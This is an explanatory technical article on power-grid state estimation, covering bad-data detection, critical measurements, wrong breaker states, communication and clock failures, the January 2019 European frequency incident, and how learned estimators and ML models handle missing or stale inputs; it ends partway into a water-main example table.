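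### An example with three meters, then four

Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines, A and B, carry it out, with negligible losses. Each meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 MW. To simplify the arithmetic, we take the state to be the two outflows instead of the voltages, so *n* = 2 and the inflow is their sum. The inflow meter reads 100 MW, and the meters on lines A and B read 60 and 50 MW, so the measured outflow exceeds the measured inflow by 10 MW.

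The best fit spreads the 10 MW gap evenly, so each residual has a size of 3.33 MW and the misfit is

*J* = 3 × 3.33² / 2² = 8.33

With one degree of freedom, the 99% limit is 6.63, so the chi-square test detects a fault. But Ω*ᵢᵢ* is 4/3 for all three meters, so all three normalized residuals are 3.33 / 1.155 = 2.89. The true inflow could be 110 MW, the flow on line A could be 50 MW, or the flow on line B could be 40 MW. Each explanation needs only one faulty meter, and all three fit the data equally well. With a threshold of 3, the program would not flag any meter as suspect.

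Now add a second meter on line B, which reads 40 MW.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Fit with three meters (MW) | Normalized residual | Fit with four meters (MW) | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 100 | 103.3 | 2.89 | 102 | 1.58 |
| Line A | 60 | 56.7 | 2.89 | 58 | 1.58 |
| Line B, first meter | 50 | 46.7 | 2.89 | 44 | 3.87 |
| Line B, second meter | 40 | – | – | 44 | 2.58 |

The misfit is (2² + 2² + 6² + 4²) / 2² = 15.0. This exceeds the limit of 9.21 for two degrees of freedom, so the test again detects a fault, and this time the 50 MW meter clearly has the largest normalized residual. Once the program removes that meter's reading, the other three fit exactly. The healthy 40 MW meter also had a suspiciously high normalized residual, 2.58, because the bad reading had pulled the fit away from it. The program removes one measurement at a time to avoid discarding healthy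 readings like this one.

The fourth meter helps locate faults on line B but not elsewhere. With this arrangement, the inflow meter and the line A meter always have equal normalized residuals. If the inflow meter were wrong by 10 MW and the others were exact, the misfit would be 10.0 and the alarm would still sound, but the program couldn't identify which of those two meters was at fault.

The estimator does not detect small errors. With three meters, if two are exact, the error in the third has to reach about 8.9 MW before the misfit exceeds the 99% limit of 6.63. A frozen meter can therefore go undetected until the real flow has moved almost 9 MW from the displayed value. A lower limit would catch it sooner but raise more false alarms, and an estimator that runs every five minutes would already raise about three a day from ordinary measurement errors at the 99% limit.

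### Measurements that nothing can check

A network is observable if its measurements determine the state uniquely, which requires *H* to have rank *n*, or *n* independent rows. *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (2012) defines a critical measurement as one whose loss makes the network unobservable.

No residual test can find an error in a critical measurement. When meter *i* has an error *g*, only (1 − *kᵢ*)*g* appears in that meter's residual. Here *kᵢ*, called the leverage, lies between 0 and 1 and is the meter's diagonal entry in *H*(*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹. In the four-meter example, each meter on line B has a leverage of 0.4, so the 10 MW error left a residual of 6 MW. A critical measurement has a leverage of 1, so its residual is always zero. If the inflow meter in the three-meter example fails, both remaining meters become critical. The misfit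 would then be zero whether line B's meter read 50 or 500 MW.

High-leverage measurements that are not quite critical are also a problem, because an error in one moves the estimate a long way and leaves only a small residual. According to *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021), most commercial energy management systems use weighted least squares (WLS) and have this weakness. As a remedy, the paper describes placing additional meters where they remove critical measurements and add redundancy around those with high leverage.

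Having many meters does not guarantee observability. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *State Estimation as In-context Tabular Prediction*, removed half of the measurements at random from a simulated 118-bus grid. That left 362 readings for 235 state variables, yet weighted least squares (WLS) returned no estimate. On a 33-bus distribution network without loops, losing all readings around a single bus made the network unobservable. WLS then returned voltage angles that were less accurate than each bus's historical average, even with the usual bad-data checks added.

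If a broken communications link removes a whole substation's readings, measurements at neighbouring substations may become critical, meaning that no remaining readings can check them. The estimator can still converge with a small misfit while being much less able to detect a bad reading than before the link broke. An operator who sees only the word "valid" will not notice the change.

### Errors that support each other

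The largest-normalized-residual test works best when there is one bad measurement. Suppose a technician enters the same wrong scale factor for both meters on line B, so they each read 50 MW when the true flow is 40 MW. The readings are now 100 MW for the inflow, 60 MW for line A, and 50 MW from each meter on line B. The misfit is 10.0, above the limit of 9.21, so the estimator detects a fault. But the normalized residuals are 3.16 for the inflow and line A meters and only 1.29 for each of the two faulty meters. The estimator therefore removes an accurate meter, and the remaining three readings fit perfectly, so it detects no further fault. If it removes the inflow meter, it reports an inflow of 110 MW instead of 100 MW.

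Some estimators minimise the sum of the absolute residuals, Σ|*rᵢ*|, which gives large errors less influence. In the original four-meter example, this method directly gives 60 and 40 MW, unaffected by the reading of 50. *JuliaGrid* (2025) describes a software package that includes such an estimator and says the method makes separate bad-data analysis unnecessary. That is true only if there are enough good readings. With three meters, a range of solutions fit equally well, and with two wrong meters on line B, this method also gives 50 MW.

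Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer*, compared the two methods on a simulated 9-bus grid with up to 30% outliers. The absolute-value method's typical voltage error was 0.022 to 0.023 times the nominal voltage, a modest improvement over about 0.0255 for WLS.

### Wrong breaker states

The estimator builds its network model from the reported positions of breakers and switches. If a reported position is wrong, correct meters can look faulty.

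Suppose the meters at the same substation correctly read 100, 60, 40 and 40 MW, but SCADA reports line B as disconnected. The model then requires zero flow on line B and an inflow equal to the flow on line A. The best fit for the inflow and the line A flow is 80 MW each, and the misfit is 1,000, above the limit of 11.34. The two meters on line B have the largest normalized residuals, 20 each, so the program first removes the meters that showed the line was in service. The inflow and line A meters still conflict, and the program has no remaining data to decide between them.

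On a large network, a wrong line status can also prevent the estimator from finding a usable solution, as it did at a regional grid operator in the hours before the North American blackout of August 2003.

Generalized state estimation treats switch positions as uncertain and estimates them together with the voltages. *A Convex Method of Generalized State Estimation using Circuit-theoretic Node-breaker Model* (2021) tests this on a model of eight substations with errors in the reported switch positions and load readings, and reports that the estimates stayed accurate.

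Some wrong switch positions are undetectable because they don't affect any present measurement. If two switches in series connect a line and one is open, no current flows, whatever the position of the other. The same applies to a generator's switch when the generator is producing nothing. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) lists these cases, along with others in which the program detects a wrong position but attributes the error to the wrong switch. An undetectable position does not harm the present estimate, but it can start to matter when somebody closes the other switch or starts the generator.

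### Errors that fit the network model

If all four meters in the example read 10% too high, they show 110, 66, 44 and 44 MW. These values balance, so the misfit is zero.

*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) explains geometrically why the residual test misses some errors. The network model allows only certain combinations of readings, and the test measures how far the actual readings are from the nearest allowed combination. Errors that move the readings from one allowed combination to another leave the residuals unchanged.

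Independent meter faults rarely combine in this way across a large area. Engineers worry about this limit mainly because of deliberate falsification, where the errors need not be independent. A small misfit shows that the data fit the model, not that they are authentic. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) states that no method can detect such errors from the measurements of one moment alone.

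### A backup database with shifted indexes

A grid operator lost its state estimator when two data sources that should have been identical contradicted each other. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters*, published in November 2020, describes the case, which did not involve AI, but does not name the company.

The company received live data from neighbouring control centres through a primary and a backup group of ICCP servers. Each group stored the incoming values in a database that used an index to link each value to a device. In the backup database, the indexes had shifted. For example, if entry 101 belongs to one breaker and entry 102 to the next, a shift of one position gives the first breaker the state of the second, and the wrong value can still look ordinary.

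1. The estimator received information that the data points on the primary servers were suspect, so it switched to the backup. Hundreds of devices in neighbouring networks appeared to change state, and measured values changed with them.
2. The estimator then received information that the backup was suspect as well. Its rule for that situation was to use the primary, so the same hundreds of points changed back.
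3. The apparent switching recurred periodically. It split the network model into two isolated areas, and the solution became invalid.
4. Staff turned off the incoming data from certain neighbouring companies and manually set devices in those networks to "closed", which removed the false split.
5. They rebooted the backup servers. This corrected the database, and the estimator's solution became valid again.

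The "suspect" marking led the estimator from correctly indexed data to a corrupted database. The estimator later returned to the correct data because of a default rule, without comparing the two databases.

While the estimator was down, so was the contingency analysis that depended on it. The company asked its reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees grid operation across a wider region, to monitor contingencies on its behalf. It also used a simpler backup method based on line outage distribution factors. Such a factor gives the share of a lost line's flow that moves to another line:

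new flow on line *a* = *fₐ* + *d* × *f_b*

Here *fₐ* and *f_b* are the flows on the two lines before line *b* is lost, and *d* is the factor. If line *a* carries 250 MW, line *b* carries 300 MW and *d* is 0.4, losing line *b* would raise the flow on line *a* to 370 MW. This calculation is fast and does not need a full solution for each contingency. But it covers only power flows, not voltages, and the factors depend on which lines are in service.

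The company's own SCADA monitoring and control kept working, and the event did not affect any transmission equipment. Investigators never found out how the indexes had shifted.

NERC recommended a dashboard that shows the values from all SCADA sources for each incoming data point next to the estimator's value and highlights differences in colour. In this case, it would have shown the conflict between the two server groups directly, without a statistical test. NERC also advised companies to write and practise plans for disabling one or more external data feeds. It further recommended that they reboot servers before changing their models, look for ways to compare databases between servers, and check that support staff receive calls in time and can work together from different places.

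A practised plan matters because disabling a feed deprives the estimator of measurements, and some of the remaining ones may become critical. Staff need to know beforehand which feeds they can do without.

### What learned estimators change

Learned estimators calculate the state using patterns from past or simulated data. Some replace WLS with a neural network, and hybrids combine the two. Their clearest advantage is that they still return an estimate when too many measurements are missing for WLS to work.

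Jolotia and Pareek used a model pretrained on artificial tables that needs no further training. It predicts the grid's current state from the current readings and 500 past sets of measurements with their state estimates. With all measurements, its errors were 11 to 57 times smaller than those of the historical average. With 5% of the measurements, it still returned a full answer, but its errors were only 1.3 to 4 times smaller. Weighted least squares gave no answer on the 30- and 118-bus grids once half the measurements were gone, which is less convenient but makes the failure obvious.

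When all measurements around six buses were wrong by eight standard deviations, the learned model's angle error also grew proportionally less than that of WLS. It rose to between 1.8 and 5 times its level on clean data, compared with 2.5 to 12.7 times for WLS with the usual bad-data tests. However, the learned model's angle error on clean data was already about 1.5 to 2 times that of WLS. The past data were also free of these errors, which a utility cannot take for granted.

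Much of the gain seems to come from the historical data itself. With 500 past examples, ridge regression, a far simpler statistical method, nearly matched the pretrained model and had lower angle errors on the two smaller networks.

Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, trained a neural estimator on about 250,000 simulated cases per grid. Its typical voltage error was up to ten times smaller than that of weighted least squares (WLS) on the 14- and 30-bus grids, but WLS was more accurate on the larger grids, which had up to 118 buses. Where WLS found no solution, the neural estimator's error was about a tenth larger than in other cases. The bad readings in these tests were wrong by three standard deviations. An error of that size produces an average normalized residual below 3, so the standard test, with a threshold of 3, would miss most of them. The tests therefore provide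 little evidence about gross errors, such as a meter stuck at zero.

GENCO has a more convincing advantage when the line data are wrong. Puech and colleagues changed the electrical properties of the simulated lines but gave both estimators the old values. WLS rejected valid measurements because they no longer fitted its model, and it more often failed to converge. GENCO, the neural estimator, uses the model as guidance rather than as a strict requirement, so the errors affected it less.

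#### Hybrids and the meaning of a small residual

Neural networks can produce state estimates that are close to the truth on average but violate the laws of power flow. Hybrid methods are meant to prevent this by placing a conventional estimator inside the network. *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability* (2026) trains a network to supply substitutes for missing measurements, which a built-in WLS estimator then uses. On 30- and 33-bus systems, this reduced the voltage error by up to 33.7% compared with training the network separately from the estimator. Networks that predicted the state directly often gave large errors in the power flows.

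Ding and colleagues built a similar hybrid and tested it on eight networks with 9 to 1,354 buses. In their results, a lower residual did not always mean that the estimate was closer to the true physical state, although they treat it as a sign of this. On the 300-bus network, the hybrid's residual measure was 0.0035 (another of their tables gives 0.035), while a conventional absolute-value estimator had 0.32. Yet the squared error of the estimated state was 0.126 for the hybrid and 0.0014 for the conventional estimator. Ding and colleagues also found that with no spare measurements, their estimator had to absorb all the measurement noise, so learning had not removed the problem of critical measurements.

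#### Switching and real measurements

A neural estimator learns the network's layout during training, so it can become inaccurate if a breaker later changes position. *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (2026) reports an average voltage error of 0.015% on the original network, which rose to between 0.072% and 0.090% after switching. About half a minute of additional training reduced the error to between 0.025% and 0.027%. But someone has to know that the switching happened, and they won't know if the breaker's state is reported incorrectly.

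*Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) uses a neural network whose structure follows the grid's connections, which avoids much of the retraining. On a 118-bus grid with PMUs at only 11 buses, its average angle error was 0.027°, and the error stayed fairly stable when lines were out of service or PMUs failed. A conventional estimator using SCADA data had an error of 0.306°, but the simulation added 20% noise to its power-flow readings and only 1% to the PMU readings, so the difference is not due to the method alone.

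Tests with field measurements are rare. *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System* (Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network on phasor measurement unit (PMU) data from an anonymous US grid with 1,493 buses, about 9% of which had PMUs. The network learned from 25,000 simulated cases. Its average angle error was 0.041° on further simulated cases and 0.851° on the field data. The field error exceeds 0.573°, which corresponds to the accuracy limit in the PMU standard.

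Training on a narrower range of loads reduced the field error to 0.177°. But this range was centred on the 2:30 p.m. SCADA snapshot, which was also the reference for the whole grid, so a program that always returned the snapshot would have scored perfectly. The test also covered only five minutes and one network configuration, so it cannot show how the estimator would behave during a disturbance.

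#### Bad data in learned estimators

Several of these designs still need a separate filter for bad data. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) presents a method that protects against inaccurate substitute values but, as the paper acknowledges, not against gross errors in live measurements. The paper therefore recommends placing a detector in front of the estimator. It also assumes that the network configuration is known.

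The filter in both PMU studies compares each input with its normal range in the training data and replaces an outlier with the training average. Unlike residual tests, it can catch a wildly wrong value from a critical meter. But it is much less sensitive than a residual test with good redundancy. If a flow averaged 50 MW in training with a standard deviation of 10 MW, a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate accepts anything from about 24 to 76 MW, so it would pass the faulty 50 MW reading from the earlier example. It could also replace a correct but unusual reading during an emergency with a normal-looking average. Moshtagh and colleagues leave it to future work to show operators which measurements the filter has marked as bad.

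Past data can help with errors that fit the network model, because a physically possible state may still be unlikely for that time and configuration. Li and colleagues combine a conventional estimator with a statistical model of past states, weighted toward periods with a similar network configuration. In simulations with deliberately falsified data, this reduced the estimation error by more than 70%. The gain depends on past data that are correct and resemble present conditions. The estimator could still miss a false state that resembles normal conditions, or treat a real but unprecedented event as bad data.

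## When communications slow down, freeze or split

A state estimator compares measurements as if they were all taken at the same moment, so it needs links that deliver values promptly and clocks that agree. If a link or clock fails, the control room can have a wrong value even when the meter is accurate. The incidents below occurred in conventional control systems without AI.

A common safeguard is the heartbeat, a short message that a device sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still working.

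| Failure | What the software receives | Wrong assumption | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | A correct value from an earlier moment | The value is current | A time stamp from the field device |
| Lost messages | Only some of the updates | Nothing has changed | Gaps in message numbers, missing heartbeats |
| Frozen value | The same number every time | The flow is steady | An age limit, a second source |
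| Clock error | A fresh value with the wrong time | Equal time stamps mean the same moment | Comparison of several clocks |
| Split servers | No heartbeat from the partner server | The partner has failed | A third machine that can still reach both |

### Delayed and lost messages

Delay does the most harm when the measured quantity is changing quickly. If the flow through a substation rises by 20 MW a minute and the inflow reading arrives 30 seconds later than the others, the inflow will appear 10 MW too low. In the earlier example with three meters, an error of about 8.9 MW in one meter was enough to trigger the chi-square alarm. The estimator would therefore report bad data even though all the meters were accurate.

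A controller that acts on delayed values can also overcorrect. Suppose an area is 100 MW short of power, and a controller that acts once a minute receives its measurements two minutes late. It orders 100 MW, which covers the shortage. But the next two measurements still show the old shortage, so it orders another 100 MW each time and creates a surplus of 200 MW. Its correction of that surplus is also based on measurements that are two minutes old.

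Some protocols resend lost messages, so the data arrives late. Others leave a gap, which the receiver can detect if the messages are numbered. When a device reports only changes, a single lost message can leave the control centre with a wrong value for a long time. If the message reporting a rise from 412 to 480 MW is lost and the flow then stays at 480 MW, the screen will show 412 MW until the control centre next polls the device.

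Heartbeats can reveal a dead link within seconds, but engineers have to decide how many may go missing before an alarm sounds. With a heartbeat every two seconds and random losses of 1%, three in a row will go missing by chance about once in 23 days. Waiting for five would reduce these false alarms to about one in 600 years, but a real failure would be detected four seconds later. These figures assume independent losses. Real losses often come in bursts, so false alarms will be more frequent.

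Overload is one cause of such bursts. NERC's *Control Network Communication Path* (2015) describes a company that had just practised switching between control centres when traffic between them saturated its router. The active control centre lost contact with the data centre that housed its SCADA servers, and its operators could no longer monitor or control their part of the grid.

### Frozen values and age limits

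The error in a frozen value grows with time:

error = rate of change × age

A flow that changes by 20 MW a minute is 200 MW away from its displayed value after ten frozen minutes. Designers can turn the formula around to set an age limit:

maximum age = tolerable error / fastest expected rate of change

If an error of 50 MW is acceptable, a reading of this flow is usable for 2.5 minutes. If an error of 0.1 m is acceptable, a reading of a reservoir level that changes by at most 0.5 m an hour is usable for 12 minutes. One age limit for all measurements would therefore be too loose for some and too strict for others. No practical age limit covers sudden events. When a line disconnects, the flow on a neighbouring line can jump by hundreds of megawatts at once.

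An age limit also requires software that records when each value was last refreshed, because data may stop updating even while the link carrying it still works. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a 2022 lesson in which a software fault after a model update let a state estimator keep solving with power readings that had stopped updating. One remedy is a counter in the field device that goes up every second and is sent along the same path as the measurements. If the counter stops, the measurements are probably stale too.

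Companies have to set these limits for their own networks. ReliabilityFirst (2023), a regional body that works under NERC, asks them how they identify stale data and at what point they can no longer rely on the state estimator.

### January 2019: frozen readings lower Europe's frequency

In January 2019, frozen readings from four power lines lowered the frequency across continental Europe for almost two days. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) is the official account by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators.

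The continental grid runs at 50 Hz, and the frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation. Load-frequency controllers, a conventional form of closed-loop control, keep each area in balance. They calculate an area control error (ACE):

ACE = (actual export − scheduled export) + *K* × (*f* − 50 Hz)

Here *f* is the frequency, and *K* is the area's expected response to a frequency change, in MW per Hz. A positive ACE means the area is generating too much, so the controller signals the area's power plants to reduce output.

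At 13:25 on 9 January, a communications link between an Austrian and a German substation failed. The German operator TenneT stopped receiving one set of measurements from four cross-border lines, which were carrying 723 MW of exports in total. The equipment sent a measurement only when it changed, so the controller kept using the last value, 723 MW.

German wind generation then fell from 34 GW to as little as 4 GW on 10 January, and the four lines began importing up to 330 MW. The controller overestimated exports by as much as 1,053 MW. It treated the error as a surplus and ordered power plants to reduce output, which created a shortage.

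#### Why the checks missed it

The controller was supposed to have two independent inputs for each line, but both were copies of the same value. They therefore matched when TenneT's staff checked them at 17:00 on 10 January. At 23:00, staff phoned neighbouring operators to compare line flows, and these matched too. But TenneT's figures for that comparison came from meters that the controller did not use. Those meters worked normally and also supplied SCADA and the state estimator.

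The two centres that coordinate the continental grid, in Germany and Switzerland, had found a contradiction hours earlier. Across the whole grid, exports and imports cancel out, both actual and scheduled. The ACEs of all areas must therefore add up to

*K*ₜₒₜₐₗ × (*f* − 50 Hz)

*K*ₜₒₜₐₗ was about 27,000 MW per Hz, so with the frequency 30 millihertz (mHz) too low, the sum should have been about −810 MW, but it was positive. The centres correctly concluded that at least one operator was using wrong data, but they could not tell from the sum which one. The next morning, TenneT compared the controller's inputs with the line flows from the other meters and found the error. It corrected the inputs at 09:37, more than 44 hours after the link had failed.

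#### How close it came to an emergency

At 21:02 on 10 January, the frequency dropped to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation since 2006. France's grid operator automatically cut about 1,700 MW of industrial consumption under contracts that allow this. According to the full investigation report, almost all the fast reserves were active, and the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without further measures, such as disconnecting more customers. ENTSO-E's *Technical report on the January 2019 significant frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the investigation, nevertheless says that supply was never endangered.

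Hourly changes in power plant output also contributed to the frequency drop. Plants change their output around the full hour to follow new trading schedules, which causes brief frequency deviations every day. ENTSO-E puts the long-lasting deviation at about 60 mHz at that moment, which leaves about 130 mHz of the drop for the hourly change. Eurelectric (2019), which represents Europe's electricity industry, objected that the frozen readings were the actual cause and that the hourly change had only made the drop worse.

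According to ENTSO-E's figures, the hourly change contributed more to the drop than the frozen readings did. But such changes were routine, and the frozen readings used up margin that the grid normally relied on to absorb them. Even 60 mHz seems high for the frozen readings alone, because dividing an error of 1,053 MW by *K*ₜₒₜₐₗ gives only about 39 mHz.

#### What the operators changed

According to ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021), best practice now requires the controller's first two inputs to have different sources and communication paths. Operators can also set an alarm for any cross-border reading that barely changes for about a minute, and compare each reading with the state estimator's value. That comparison could have exposed the 2019 fault. The alarm would probably have sounded within minutes, although it can also sound when a flow really is steady.

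Another new alarm uses electrical time, which counts every 50 cycles of the grid as one second and so falls behind when the frequency is low. Over four hours (14,400 seconds), a frequency 30 mHz too low costs

14,400 × 0.03 / 50 = 8.6 seconds.

The alarm sounds when electrical time shifts by at least 6 seconds within four hours, equivalent to an average frequency deviation of about 21 mHz. In January 2019, electrical time lost an average of about 5.6 seconds per four hours until the next morning, so the alarm might not have sounded overnight. The loss then rose to about 10 seconds per four hours during the day, which would have triggered the alarm. The alarm is useful because it doesn't depend on any line measurement and can reveal an error the responsible operator has missed.

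### Hold, replace or stop

When software detects that a value is missing or too old, it can keep using the last value, switch to a preset one, or stop the action that depends on the value.

| Response | Safer when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | The gap is short and the quantity changes slowly | The quantity can change a lot before fresh data return |
| Switch to a preset value | One assumption is safe whatever the truth, such as "reservoir full" where the only danger is an overflow | Errors in either direction cause harm, or users mistake the preset for a measurement |
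| Stop | The equipment has a safe resting state | Stopping causes harm itself, as with pumps that supply a hospital |

In January 2019, holding the reading at 723 MW was nearly right at first but wrong by 1,053 MW at worst. A preset of zero would have been wrong by 723 MW immediately, but by no more than 330 MW once the lines were importing. Suspending the controller would have prevented its wrong orders but left real imbalances in TenneT's area without automatic correction. Switching to the other meters on the same lines would have been better than any of these.

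The safer response can change as an outage continues. A pumping station that loses contact with its control centre might hold its last command for 15 minutes, during which the reservoir from the earlier example would rise by about 0.13 m. It could then switch to a preset pumping rate close to normal consumption, and stop if the float switch in the reservoir trips. Engineers need to program this sequence into the station's own controller in advance, because the control centre cannot reach the station during the outage.

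A held or preset value also needs a quality flag that stays with it all the way to any AI program that uses it.

### Clock errors

In a PMU, an error in the clock becomes an error in the measured angle:

angle error = 360° × *f* × clock error

At 60 Hz, a clock error of 1 microsecond shifts the measured voltage angle by 0.0216°, and an error of 1 millisecond shifts it by 21.6°. Suppose the voltages at the two ends of a line are actually 10° apart. A 1-microsecond clock error at one end changes the measured difference by about 0.2%. A 1-millisecond error changes it to 31.6° or −11.6°, and the negative value would mean power was flowing in the opposite direction.

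Most PMUs get their time from GPS and can rely on internal clocks for only a short period without it, according to the Department of Energy (2020). The PMU accuracy limit of 0.573° mentioned earlier corresponds to a timing error of about 26.5 microseconds at 60 Hz. An internal clock that is wrong by one part in 100 million will drift that far in 44 minutes.

The network time protocol (NTP), which many computers use to set their clocks, is typically accurate to about 1 millisecond, according to PAC World's *Digital Substations IEC 61850 Time Related Issues*. That is good enough for recording disturbances, where the North American standard allows 2 milliseconds, but far too coarse for a phasor measurement unit (PMU).

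Comparing clocks can reveal a faulty one, unless they all use the same faulty source. In January 2016, a bug in the GPS control system caused a 13-microsecond time error, as PAC World reports. This corresponds to a phase-angle error of 0.28° at 60 Hz. The differences between PMU angles would still be correct if every PMU's clock had the same error, but they would be wrong if only some clocks followed the faulty signal.

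Backup power can also fail at the source of the time signal. RNT Foundation's *NIST Loses Time* (2025) reports that NIST, the US civil timekeeper, lost 4.8 microseconds in December 2025 when emergency generators failed to start during a power cut. The error would not have affected many critical users, because they rely on GPS, which takes its time from the US Naval Observatory.

#### A replacement clock that was almost 20 years slow

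Much larger clock errors can disable SCADA itself. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a company that had not replaced a failed GPS clock, which created a single point of failure. Over the first two days, staff responded to an alarm, confirmed the clock failure and planned a replacement. They installed the new clock on the third day, and time differences then appeared between workstations. On the fourth day, they forced the servers to use the new clock, which was 1,024 weeks behind, and the monitoring and control connections failed. Staff restored operation by disconnecting the clock and reconfiguring the servers.

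The size of the error suggests that it came from the way GPS counts weeks. The traditional GPS signal uses a ten-bit week number, which returns to zero after 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. A receiver that assigns the number to the wrong cycle can show the wrong date but the correct time of day and day of the week. One of NERC's lessons is therefore to check the date as well as the time whenever a clock is new or its settings have changed.

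A clock this far behind can also make an age limit ineffective. Software commonly calculates a message's age as the current time minus the message's time stamp. On a server that is 1,024 weeks behind, a new message from a correctly set device has an age of about −19.6 years. If the software only checks whether the age is above ten seconds, it will accept this message and also one that is an hour old. The check therefore also has to reject time stamps later than the server's own time.

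After the event, the company set its servers to use one another and the network switches as trusted time sources. Its new design has four GPS clocks and internal oscillators that keep time when the GPS signal fails. If one clock is wrong, the other three can override it, but as with redundant sensors, this doesn't help if all four have the same fault, such as outdated software.

### Two servers in charge at once

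Many control centres have a primary server and a standby that takes over when it stops receiving the primary's heartbeat signal. The signal also stops arriving if the primary is healthy but the link between the servers has failed. Both servers may then act as primary, a condition engineers call split brain.

If the link between two servers fails, each can accept data and send commands without the other. Suppose an operator marks a line as "do not energise" because a crew is working on it. The mark is stored only in the database of the server the operator is using, so an operator or program connected to the other server will not see it. Once the link returns, someone has to reconcile the two databases.

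A third machine at another site can prevent two servers from acting as primary at the same time. Each server may act as primary only while it belongs to a group with more than half of the machines. If one of three machines loses contact with the other two, only those two can continue. With only two machines, neither has a majority after the link fails. The drawback is that a healthy server must stop when it can't reach the others.

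PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), by a large US grid operator, summarises three cases in which failures between control centres disrupted monitoring and control:

- **A connection that was up but carried no data.** Maintenance on a backup power supply at one control centre caused a firewall outage. An addressing fault then blocked data, although the encrypted connection between the centres was still active.
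- **Two primaries.** The encrypted connection failed for an unknown reason, and two communication servers both became primary. Their databases no longer matched, and the EMS had to restart from scratch.
- **A link that worked in one direction.** A leased data line degraded until traffic could pass only one way. The servers appeared healthy but were not transmitting data.

A heartbeat that only shows that a server is running would miss the first and third failures. A better heartbeat uses the same path as the operational data and requires a reply, so that it tests both directions. PJM's lessons include stronger heartbeats, more than two machines in a redundant group, and operations staff at the backup centre during routine operation.

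Automatic recovery can make an outage longer. NERC's *EMS Recovery Strategy* describes a system that briefly lost communication with one critical program. The system's recovery process then rebooted every server and workstation, and operators had no monitoring or control for 47 minutes.

### Backup paths and failed switchovers

Maintenance can temporarily remove redundancy that still appears on the network diagram. NERC's *Quick Reference Guide* (2023) describes a transmission owner that took a microwave path out of service for planned work and rerouted its circuits to an optical fibre. The fibre then failed, and the company lost monitoring and control of several remote substations for 11 hours and 30 minutes. Some protective relays also lost their communications.

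The same guide describes a switchover in which one firewall did not fully take over from another, so data from other control centres arrived intermittently and with quality problems. The company lost monitoring for more than 30 minutes, until it moved to its backup control centre. An automatic switchover that triggers only when data stop completely may not react to such a fault.

Even a planned switch between control centres can disrupt monitoring. NERC's *Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA* (2018) describes how a company lost part of its monitoring for more than 30 minutes while moving SCADA from its alternate to its primary control centre, because a telecom supplier's circuits were interrupted. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a further lesson in June 2026 on SCADA failover, the switch from a primary system to its backup.

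### How often control rooms lose these functions

NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 88 reported events in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020 in which a control centre lost an energy management system (EMS) function for at least 30 minutes. The median outage lasted 60 minutes in 2018 and 2019 and 62.5 minutes in 2020. None of the events led to the loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. Because the report excludes outages under 30 minutes, the typical outage is probably shorter than these medians.

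The falling total is weak evidence of better reliability because the reporting rules changed. Since April 2019, the mandatory standard in the United States and several Canadian provinces has clearly required reports only for a complete loss of monitoring or control. Companies can still report partial losses voluntarily, but NERC found that many apparently no longer thought they had to. Reported losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020, and nobody reported a loss of ICCP in 2020. But reported losses of SCADA, probably the most serious type, rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020.

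NERC also acknowledges improvements, such as around-the-clock support teams that fix many problems within 30 minutes. But reports from Canadian reliability coordinators rose from four in 2018 to nine in 2020, and some of these coordinators continued to report partial losses.

The absence of lost load is reassuring, but it does not prove that operating without these functions is safe. The events totaled perhaps a few hundred hours over three years, spread across many companies, so few are likely to have coincided with a serious disturbance. Of the 220 events, 103 affected the state estimator or contingency analysis. In those cases, an AI program that ranks contingencies from the estimator's output would have lacked reliable, up-to-date input when operators had also lost the conventional calculation.

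The figures also end before the recent growth of AI in control rooms. NERC has since revised its guidance, and its *Agenda* (2024) lists a reference document on losing EMS functions for approval that September.

Of the 203 events whose causes NERC had analysed, 67 had a root cause in management or organisation, the largest category. These causes included poor planning of changes and too few resources. NERC recommends involving every affected department when planning work and having colleagues review designs and tests more thoroughly. It also warns that two suppliers' lines may meet at one hub even if they follow different routes, and advises companies to test their redundancy by simulating a failure at that hub.

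## What machine-learning models do with missing, stale or contradictory inputs

When too many measurements go missing, a conventional state estimator fails to produce a solution, and the operators notice. A learned state estimator still produces output, as do most forecasting models, anomaly detectors and controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and that output can look normal.

### Why a trained model still answers

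A trained model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, sometimes millions. Training adjusts them until the average error on past examples is small. The trained formula produces an output for any complete list of inputs unless its designers add a way to withhold one.

A typical neural network needs a value for every input, so a separate program first fills any gaps, usually with an average or the last value received. Some decision-tree programs accept a missing value and follow a default branch. In both cases, the operator sees the output but not that an input was missing.

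### How a filled-in value can hide a burst main

Suppose the pressure in a water main averages 5.0 bar with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar. A detector sounds an alarm when a reading is more than 3 standard deviations from the average, so anything below 4.4 bar triggers it. The main starts to crack shortly after 02:00 and bursts at 02:12. The water floods the transmitter's chamber, and the signal stops.

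| Time | True pressure (score) | Received | Gap filled with the average (score) | Gap filled with the last value (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
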